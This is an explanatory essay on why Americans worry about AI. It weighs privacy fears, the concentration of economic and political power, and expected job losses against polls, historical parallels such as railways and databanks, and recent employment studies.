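In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to a face-search website and a language model. When they looked at strangers on the Boston subway, the system found photographs of the same face online, extracted a name and looked up details such as a home address. The students did not release their software, but they had built it from products that anyone could already buy.

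Detectives could always follow a suspect to find out where he lived, but this took so much work that they did it to few people. Similarly, a manager can read a few suspicious emails but has no time to read everybody's. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Starbucks and other large employers were using AI software to analyse staff messages for misconduct and changes in mood.

### Do people really care?

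Sceptics reply that people who say they value privacy give it up for very little, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In an experiment published in 2017, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. The offer of a pizza made students much less likely to give false addresses to protect their friends, whatever they had earlier said about privacy. Chatbot users also seem relaxed about privacy. In a Deloitte survey cited by Christakis, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot.

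But among American adults who don't use chatbots, 54% told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason. Those who gave this reason make up about 28% of all American adults. It is only a stated reason, though, and even more non-users (60%) said they just weren't interested.

How much people will accept for their data also depends heavily on whether they start with privacy. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and let them exchange it for the other. Among shoppers who started with the $10 card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with the $12 card exchanged it for the anonymous one. Both groups were choosing between the same two cards, so neither figure is the "true" value of privacy. A company that trains on chats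 by default likewise starts its customers with the less private option.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means information flows in the way people have reason to expect in a given setting, so people can still care about information they have shared. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to consult a specialist. If the doctor told her employer the same thing, that would violate her privacy, even though she had disclosed the illness willingly. Lapine's complaint is of this kind, because she had agreed to the photographs but not to their use outside her medical file.

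Chatbots are too new to have settled rules about privacy. Someone describing symptoms to one may expect a doctor's discretion or may think of it as a search engine. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. When presented with various ways of sharing chat data, users objected less if the person had consented or the data was anonymous, but it made no clear difference whether a hospital or a technology company received the data. This only partly fits Nissenbaum's theory, under which the recipient should matter a great deal.

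Many people may also share data because they think resistance is pointless. In 2015 Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,506 American adults about marketing. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and also that they had come to accept having little control. People who knew more about marketers' use of data were more willing to trade theirs for a discount, which is hard to explain by ignorance. Ignorance probably matters too with chatbots, since a British study that Christakis cites found that 76% of users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

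People who are resigned to data collection behave like people who don't care about it until they have an easy way to refuse. Apple offered one in 2021, when it required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Most users said no. Because refusing took one tap and had no downside for them, this doesn't show how much convenience they would have given up for privacy, but it is poor support for the view that people don't mind being tracked.

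### Portable cameras

The fear that a machine will record people without their consent is at least as old as the hand-held camera. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, which amateurs could carry and use without a darkroom. Two years later the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in the Harvard Law Review. Their main target was newspaper gossip, but they also saw that the law did not protect people from new cameras. When people had to pose for a portrait, a court could enforce their agreement with the photographer. Someone photographed secretly by a stranger had no agreement to enforce. Warren and Brandeis therefore argued for a right "to be let alone" that did not depend on a contract.

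Legal protection against unwanted photography came slowly and was only partial. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. After a public outcry, the state banned the commercial use of people's portraits without their consent the following year. People remained largely free to photograph strangers in the street, more of them bought cameras, and the alarm faded.

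That outcome was tolerable partly because a photograph of a stranger did not reveal who the stranger was. Face search removes this protection. People got used to cameras, but that is weak evidence that they will get used to camera glasses that can identify them. Inference also widens the gap that Warren and Brandeis described. The Kodak let photographers take pictures without the subject's cooperation, and a language model can now infer private facts that a person never disclosed.

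### Computer databanks

Databanks, the large computer files of personal records that governments and businesses built from the 1960s, are the closer parallel. In the United States, a federal plan to combine government statistics in a single data centre collapsed in the late 1960s after members of Congress attacked it as a threat to privacy. *Safeguards for Privacy*, a chapter of a 1973 report by a government advisory committee, proposed letting people prevent information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Training an AI model on someone's request for medical advice without their consent is hard to reconcile with that principle.

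The public shared the committee's worry. *Public Concerned About Privacy* (1979) reports a survey by the pollster Louis Harris in which two out of three Americans were concerned about the threat from business and government databanks. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* (1980) described Harris findings that slightly more than half the public saw computers as a threat to privacy and that 80% thought they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Yet 60% said computers had improved the quality of life. Because the last two figures total 140%, at least 40% of Americans must have held both of those views.

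### Why approval has not followed for AI

People in 1980 could therefore fear for their privacy and still approve of the technology, and this fear was almost as common then as it is now. Two thirds worried about databanks then, and 71% now expect AI to make their information less secure, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Most of the difference in approval must be due to something other than the amount of worry.

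The difference is partly due to timing. Harris asked people what computers had already done, about 25 years after businesses began buying them, while most polls on AI are about what it will do. Americans may give AI more credit once they can look back on what it has done.

But people also expected more from computers than they do from AI. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that 87% of adults thought computers would improve education and 79% thought the same of healthcare. 64% even considered credit-rating databanks worthwhile, though these were an obvious target for privacy campaigners. The magazine was for computer hobbyists and surveyed only 300 adults, so these figures are a rough guide at best. Still, only 27% of people in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll expected AI to do more good than harm in education, and sampling error can't explain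 a gap that large. Americans in the 1970s appear to have thought they were getting something valuable in return for the risk.

The 1976 survey also suggests that people don't turn against a technology simply because they can't avoid it. Ninety-two per cent of the adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers. Most of them still expected benefits, and 60% believed engineers could design systems that protected data privacy.

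The legal climate was also different in the 1970s. Congress regulated credit records in 1970 and federal agencies' files in 1974, and the Harvard Business Review (1975) told managers to expect privacy laws throughout the country. The United States still has no general federal law on consumer privacy, although King and colleagues count 20 states with their own. Even with the early laws, two thirds of the public were still worried in 1979. But Americans now judge AI after decades of data breaches and online tracking that the public of 1980 had not experienced.

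People can also accept a technology without approving of it. In December 1980, the journalist John Leo described Americans who feared that computers would destroy privacy and eliminate jobs. According to Discover's *Look Back*, he predicted that everyone would accept computers "because there is no alternative". Harris's 60% suggests that many people had better reasons for accepting them. The share of Americans using AI chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, but opinion of AI did not improve.

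## Why do people fear that AI will concentrate power?

People who fear that AI will concentrate power may be worried about economic power, political power or power over individuals. Economic power goes to the firms that own the leading models and the chips that run them, and that collect the profits. Political power comes from lobbying and campaign money, and from what AI lets governments do to their citizens. Insurers, banks and employers gain power over individuals when they use AI to make decisions that those affected cannot question.

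People often mention ownership and jobs together. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, a poll that let Americans answer in their own words, about one in five raised job losses, automation or wealth going to those who own the technology. One woman expected the rich to get richer "while the bottom half sinks lower". The pollster counted these worries as one theme, so the figure doesn't show how many people raised ownership alone.

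### The advantages of size

A developer must pay to train a model before the model has any customers. The training cost is the same however many people use the model, which favours large companies. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with 100 million subscribers needs to recover $10 from each, while a firm with one million needs to recover $1,000. The larger firm can charge less, attract more customers and use the income to train its next model.

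Most software has this advantage of scale, but AI is also expensive to run. Every answer uses computing power, so a successful developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips and data centres to hold them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones.

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion in capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. Some of this money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but very few companies could afford even a tenth of the total. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), a majority of Americans thought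 companies were investing too much in AI.

Some of these companies also own stakes in their competitors. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both.

Open-weight models work against this concentration. Their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt the model. Many companies can then offer the same model and compete on price, and the developer can't withdraw it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivalled much more expensive American models. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost under $6 million. After the release,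 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

That figure left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it understated the cost of building such a model. Developers can also stop publishing their weights, as Alibaba has done with some of its largest models. A small firm running an open-weight model still needs chips, which it often rents from the same few cloud companies. Open weights therefore limit what anyone can charge for what last year's models could do, but they do much less to spread ownership of the newest models or of the computers.

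### Who will get the gains?

In the October 2026 poll by ABC News and its partners, 54% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, while 8% thought it very likely. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its exact figures deserve less weight than ABC's. But Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports a similar result from Blue Rose Research, a firm that mostly advises Democrats. People who distrusted the claim that AI's productivity "benefits everyone" outnumbered those who trusted it by 20 points.

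Someone who expected AI to make nine people in ten better off could still truthfully say that it would not benefit "everyone". ABC's question about inequality avoids this problem, but inequality can grow even when everyone gains.

Richer people are more hopeful about what AI will do for them. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 52% of people in households earning over $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those in households earning under $50,000. The richest group was small, but a 26-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet ABC found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality, so many well-off people seem to expect inequality to grow even if they benefit.

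Party makes a much bigger difference. In ABC's poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. Democrats worry more about inequality in general, so some of this gap probably has little to do with AI.

Many Americans want AI companies to share the profits. Gizmodo reports that 55% of Blue Rose's respondents agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates. This was nearly double the support for letting them profit as much as the free market allows. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. The result suggests that many people who distrust the industry would like to own part of it, though support for such a large transfer of property might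 fall if people heard arguments about its effect on investment or on their own pension funds.

### Little trust in companies or government

Gallup found in May 2026 that only 27% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down four points from a year earlier. Trust among adults under 30 fell from 30% to 20%, which accounts for roughly half of that decline. Trust also fell among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting party group.

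A better-known figure comes from Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll, in which only 5% of Americans believed that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. This figure is easy to misread, because 54% said they didn't know enough to say and only 37% said that AI's leaders did not represent them. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who felt represented was still 5%, but the share saying that AI's leaders did not represent them had risen to 47%. The share without a view had fallen by nearly as much.

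People who said they knew more about AI were not much more trusting. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 9% thought AI's leaders represented them and 64% thought they did not. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 1% and 29%, and most of the rest said they didn't know. People rated their own knowledge, so this is weak evidence about the effect of real expertise, but it suggests that the industry can't count on undecided people to take its side as they learn more.

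Americans have even less confidence in the government than in AI companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have become less confident than Republicans in government regulation. Some of that shift is probably a response to Trump's return to the White House.

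Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, the largest group trusted neither party on the issue, and only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, as Labow reports. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side would handle AI better (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The parties' leads on AI are small and vary by pollster. Fox's April poll put Democrats five points ahead, while a New York Times/Siena poll in September put Republicans slightly ahead (Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

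Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61%.

### Political influence

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a network of political groups that started with more than $100 million. The network opposed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, and he lost his bid for Congress in 2026. His defeat gave other politicians a reason to be careful, though it doesn't prove that the money decided the race.

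*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The poll was conducted for an organisation that Bores then launched. Few people would choose the billionaires, so the result is weak evidence of which policies voters want. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

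*Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) has more useful evidence, although Navigator is a progressive pollster that tests political messages. In April it asked Americans to pick up to three industries with too much influence over US politics, and 34% picked technology and AI companies. Oil and gas companies were the most common choice, at 40%. In July 65% of people in competitive congressional districts agreed that the heads of AI companies were part of a "corrupt elite" who manipulate politics for profit. The wording encouraged an angry answer, but respondents could choose a more positive statement instead, and only 22% did.

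After meeting technology executives at the White House in September 2026, Trump said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This gave people another reason to suspect that the industry writes its own rules.

The fear that governments will use AI against their own citizens is harder to measure. In a poll by Rasmussen Reports (2025) and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, 42% of likely voters thought people would use AI more to control others over the next decade, while 33% thought they would use it more to empower individuals. The pollsters didn't specify who would do the controlling. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked about particular uses. Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets, by 51% to 36%, but were almost evenly split on using it in surveillance for security (45% in favour and 44% against). Many people seem to accept much more state power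 if they think it will protect them.

### Decisions that people cannot question

Americans are more comfortable with AI helping police than with AI screening applications and insurance claims. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 53% were comfortable with AI helping police to identify suspects, but only 30% were comfortable with it screening job applications, 27% loan applications and 23% health insurance claims. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac business professor, suggested that people see police use as protecting society, while the other uses affect them personally.

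People may also care whose interests an AI system serves. Yam and colleagues found in June 2026 that, of the healthcare tasks they listed, Americans were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. Translation helps the patient, whereas an insurer saves money whenever its software denies a claim.

The fear extends to AI managers. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule.

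There is good evidence that automated decisions can do serious harm. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state demanded repayment with heavy penalties and took money from wages and tax refunds. Officials later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that it had been wrong in 93% of them. Many of the accused did not know what they were supposed to have done, which made it hard to appeal.

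The Michigan system used fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, but the harm came largely from the state acting on the computer's findings before anybody had checked them. Modern AI could make fewer mistakes, and human officials can also be careless or biased. But officials may check a system's findings even less if it is more accurate. A machine-learning model can also be harder to question than fixed rules, because even its developer may be unable to say why it rejected a particular person.

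In ABC's poll, 62 per cent of Americans, including most supporters of each party, saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI. This related worry is about dependence more than unfair treatment, but dependence would also strengthen the companies that supply the AI.

### Railways, oil and electricity

Americans have often campaigned against the owners of a technology while wanting more of it. In the 1850s about 6,000 Wisconsin farmers mortgaged their farms to buy railway shares, because a railway would let them sell crops in distant cities. Many of the railway companies failed after a financial panic in 1857, and the farmers still owed money on their mortgages.

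By the 1870s, farmers across the Midwest were organising against the railways through an association called the Grange, mainly over prices. Competition kept rates down between big cities, but a town with only one line had to pay what the company asked, which could be more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. Several states passed laws to limit rates. In 1887 Congress required charges for rail transport between states to be "reasonable and just" and created a commission to enforce the rule.

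Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880. It had obtained secret discounts from railways, so its smaller rivals paid more to ship the same product. Customers benefited as the price of kerosene for lamps fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in the mid-1880s, but the company's reputation still suffered. From 1902 the journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oil producer, published a detailed account of its methods. Her readers objected to how Standard Oil treated competitors, though they kept buying kerosene. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up.

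Holding companies bought control of local electricity suppliers, and by 1932 eight of them controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned industry. That year the group built by the Chicago businessman Samuel Insull collapsed, and many small investors lost their savings. Franklin Roosevelt attacked Insull by name in his presidential campaign, and in 1935 Congress restricted holding companies. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity at the time, because private companies saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. Farmers formed cooperatives, borrowed from the federal government and built the lines themselves.

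The campaigners' demands included cheaper freight, fair treatment of small refiners and power lines to farms. They did not ask for fewer trains or less electric light. There are no polls to show how many people shared their demands.

### Do people want AI but resent its owners?

People probably make the same distinction with AI, viewing the companies less favourably than the technology. In July 2026, Navigator Research found that 23% of people in competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, a net favourability of minus 42. AI itself had a net favourability of minus 20 in NBC's national poll in March 2026. The two polls covered different voters, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Navigator's national survey from December 2025, 77% of Americans said they used AI, and 54% were comfortable using it.

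The public distinguishes between AI and its owners much less clearly than it did with railways or electricity. Many Americans dislike both the technology and its owners, and a majority in ABC's poll called AI bad for society. Most Americans would oppose a data centre in their community, whereas towns competed to attract railways.

One reason may be that much of the harm people expect from AI would remain even if AI companies had different owners. A publicly owned company could share its profits more widely, but criminals could still use its products for voice-cloning scams, and employers could still use them to replace staff. Lower prices would make those scams more profitable and give employers a stronger reason to replace people, whereas cheaper freight solved most of a farmer's problem with the railway.

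People may therefore distinguish more between their own use of AI and everyone else's than between AI and its owners. Half of Americans told ABC that AI was good for them personally. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot to plan a holiday and still object when an employer uses one to sort job applications. A nineteenth-century farmer, by contrast, had little reason to mind if his neighbours also sent their wheat by train.

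### What competition can fix

The opposing case is that AI is unusually competitive for such an expensive industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies all develop advanced models, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. Customers can often switch in minutes. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 calculated that the price of using a model with the abilities of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Several companies offer capable chatbots free, so a student with a phone can use technology that no government had a decade ago.

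History also gives some reason to expect that most of the gains will go to users. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Customers received most of the rest through better products and lower prices.

This is a strong answer to the fear that one company will control access to AI and charge what it likes, but a weaker one to the fear of inequality. Even a small percentage of an enormous gain could make a few people extremely rich, and Nordhaus's average doesn't show which customers benefited or what happened to workers whose skills lost their value. Free access might not last, since investors are paying for much of it in the hope of later profits. Open-weight models should limit how far prices can rise, as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones.

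Competition does less to limit political power. Rival companies can lobby together against a law that would cost them all money, as American railways often did. But rivals don't always agree. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation and opposes Leading the Future. Such disagreements give politicians some protection from any one company, but ordinary voters still have far less money to spend than either side.

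Competition helps least with decisions about individuals, because the person an AI system assesses usually didn't choose the system. An insurer can choose from a dozen models at prices that fall each year, but a patient whose claim it rejects gains nothing from that choice and may find it hard to change insurers. A right to an explanation and to an appeal decided by a person would help the patient.

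## Why do people expect AI to take jobs?

Pollsters have asked Americans about machines and jobs since the 1950s, and the answers depend on whose jobs the question covers. In 1965 Louis Harris asked people whether automation threatened them at work. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of such polls, reports that only 8% said yes, while more than three quarters said it would make no difference. Politicians were more worried. President Kennedy had said in 1962 that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade, and in 1964 Congress created a commission to study the problem. Unemployment was low and falling by 1965, so people could see automation as a national problem without fearing for their own jobs.

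### A question repeated over 35 years

Questions about jobs in general give a better long-term record. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". In 2018 GovAI, a research centre then based at the University of Oxford, asked a new sample the same question about "automation and AI". According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, about the same share of people disagreed as in the earlier surveys. Compared with 2003, the share who agreed was 12 percentage points lower and the share who answered "don't know" was 18 points higher.

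If nobody gave any other answer, disagreement was about six points lower than in 2003. Americans appeared less confident than before that automation creates jobs, but no more convinced that it destroys them.

Differences between the surveys could partly explain both changes. "Automation and AI" covers more of the economy than "computers and factory automation", and in 2018 many people had little idea what AI might do, so more of them may have had no opinion. The NSF also interviewed people by telephone, while GovAI surveyed them online. Telephone interviewers often don't read out "don't know" as an option, whereas a web page can show it beside the others. The research GovAI cites is divided on whether this matters. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, which may have raised the older figures for agreement.

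The NSF's question gave no date, which could have affected people's answers. GovAI tested this by randomly assigning people to versions that mentioned 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers did not differ significantly between versions.

Someone who expects machines to create exactly as many jobs as they eliminate should also disagree with the statement, so the series can't show how many people expected a loss.

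### Job fears in 2026

In recent polls, Gallup asks people directly how AI will affect the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and Pew asks about the next 20. The Pew figures below come from Park.

| Expect AI to reduce US jobs | Earlier survey | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, all adults | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Gallup, aged 18–29 | 62% (2025) | 75% |
| Gallup, aged 45–59 | 75% (2025) | 84% |
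| Pew, all adults | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Pew, aged 18–29 | 61% (2024) | 73% |
| Pew, aged 30–49 | 66% (2024) | 74% |
| Pew, aged 50–64 | 69% (2024) | 72% |
| Pew, aged 65 and over | 58% (2024) | 63% |

Only 5% of Pew's respondents thought AI would lead to more jobs, and 10% thought it would make little difference. Another 14% chose "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Offering that option may explain why the share expecting fewer jobs was lower in Pew's survey than in Gallup's. Opinion changed fastest in Quinnipiac's polls, where the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

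Until recently, young adults were more hopeful than older adults about AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, 14% of under-30s told Gallup that AI would increase the number of jobs, but only 5% did in 2026. They are now about as pessimistic as other adults on this question. But they view AI in general more negatively than older people do, so their forecast about the number of jobs can't fully explain that view. The same forecast may still matter more to people with most of their careers ahead of them.

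Many people who expect job losses do not think AI is harmful overall. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs but only 39% said it does more harm than good, so at least 40% held the first view without the second.

Many Europeans also fear that AI will take jobs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. Stan's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission has found similar fears among younger workers.

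### Current jobs and future careers

Most workers think their own job is safe, much as they did in 1965. In August 2025 YouGov surveyed its opt-in panels in nine Western countries, including the United States. Depending on the country, 45% to 66% of people thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. But only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job, and at most 9% were very worried.

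People were somewhat more worried about AI's effect on their future careers than on their current jobs. In the four English-speaking countries, 33% to 36% were worried about their future careers. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the worried outnumbered the unworried by ten percentage points, but in every country most people of that age were not worried about their current jobs.

Before modern AI, few workers had seen automation replace a colleague. In the 2008 General Social Survey, a long-running academic study, only 16% of full-time workers aged 25 to 62 who used computers in their jobs had heard of computers or other automation replacing jobs at their workplace in the previous three years. Many people may therefore base their forecasts of job losses across the country on news and what they know AI can do, but judge the risk to their own job by what has happened at work.

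The difference between current jobs and future careers also makes economic sense. An employer can cut staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer people as others leave. This protects people who already have jobs but hurts those looking for their first.

### American payroll records

Studies of AI and employment usually start by estimating how "exposed" each occupation is, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, several prominent studies then compare these estimates with recent employment figures.

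The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It covers between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

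Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed ones. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms seem to have caused this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and it was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people used AI more to assist their work, employment was flat or rising.

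The 19% is how far young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If 100 young people had worked in exposed jobs at the start, there would now be 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 that growth of 10% would have produced. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job both lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the others, so the gap could exaggerate how many young people AI has kept out of work altogether.

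The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and people in occupations exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But there is similar evidence from other sources. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

### France and Canada disagree

Hiring in France follows a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

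Firms that said they used AI heavily did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Hiring had fallen, but so had the number of contracts ending. Total employment can therefore stay the same while young people find it much harder to get hired.

By contrast, a Statistics Canada study published in late October 2026 found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left jobs. The study used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from 2006 to August 2026. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (McGrath, 2026) reports that, among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs where AI was likely to replace human work fell from 3.2% in the six months before November 2022 to 3% in the six months before August 2026. The rate fell further in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%.

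Hiring fell by about 6% in the jobs vulnerable to AI and by more than 17% in the jobs that AI should have affected least. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the vulnerable jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said AI was no doubt changing how people work but "may not be eliminating entire jobs right now".

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different age groups. People aged 15 to 29 include many teenagers working in shops and restaurants, while the ADP study looks at people at the age when careers usually start. Canada has also had rapid population growth and a trade dispute with the United States. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. In it, Mehdi and Frenette said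 they couldn't separate the effects of AI from the effects of the pandemic, population change and trade.

The Bank of Canada reached a somewhat different conclusion from Statistics Canada. It found that unemployed workers' chances of finding a job had fallen more in occupations highly exposed to AI, while the rate at which people left or lost jobs had stayed similar across occupations. Its comparison starts in 2019, so some of the change may predate ChatGPT.

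### Missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the country had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would have predicted. The shortfall was between 4% and 5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

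The 1.5 million is an estimate of jobs that might have existed, and it depends on which years are used to draw the trend. The fall of 700,000 is a firmer figure, but it began in the same period as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom, both of which the researchers name as possible causes. They also found that the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries that widely use AI, but had hardly changed in the wider economy. This is better evidence of a link with AI, though technology companies, which adopt AI early, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

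The Burning Glass figures and the ADP study can both be right about total employment, because ADP's sample leaves out new firms and firms that closed, and employment in the sample grew faster than national employment. "White-collar" is also a different category from "exposed to AI".

### Competing explanations

Researchers struggle to isolate AI's effect on jobs because other things changed around the time ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Employers had also hired an unusually large number of people in 2020 and 2021. In Canada, for example, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding rose above 5% in those years, then fell to 2.5% by 2022 and 1.9% by 2026. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT was released. The Star's *Young Americans become more hostile to AI, fearing job losses* (2026) adds that American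 companies adopted AI rapidly while the economy was weakening.

Remote work is another possible cause. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that employers have less reason to hire young people when staff work from home. This effect is hard to separate from that of AI because both affect the same office jobs. *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for French office jobs to the finding that work people can do from home is easier to automate.

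American graduates were also losing their advantage long before chatbots appeared. Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the unemployment gap between young university graduates and people with only a high-school education was the narrowest since the late 1970s, mainly because graduates had been finding jobs more slowly for decades (summarised in All4Ed, 2026). In *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, Guastella (2026) reports that a separate Burning Glass analysis also found a narrower gap, and says the job market for people without degrees may be the best in years.

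Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap for young workers remained when they left out technology firms and computer jobs, and when they allowed for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening after interest rates peaked. But it shrank when they allowed for differences in education between occupations. Something other than AI could be hurting graduates, or AI could be hurting them because it is good at the textbook knowledge they learned. They say in their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

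Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also be misleading, because successful firms may be more likely to invest in it. A euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect more employment growth. These firms may grow partly by taking customers from rivals, which then need fewer staff. Genre and Parpais report that when the bank asked some 7,000 French firms directly about AI's effect on employment, they expected it to be moderately negative over the next three years.

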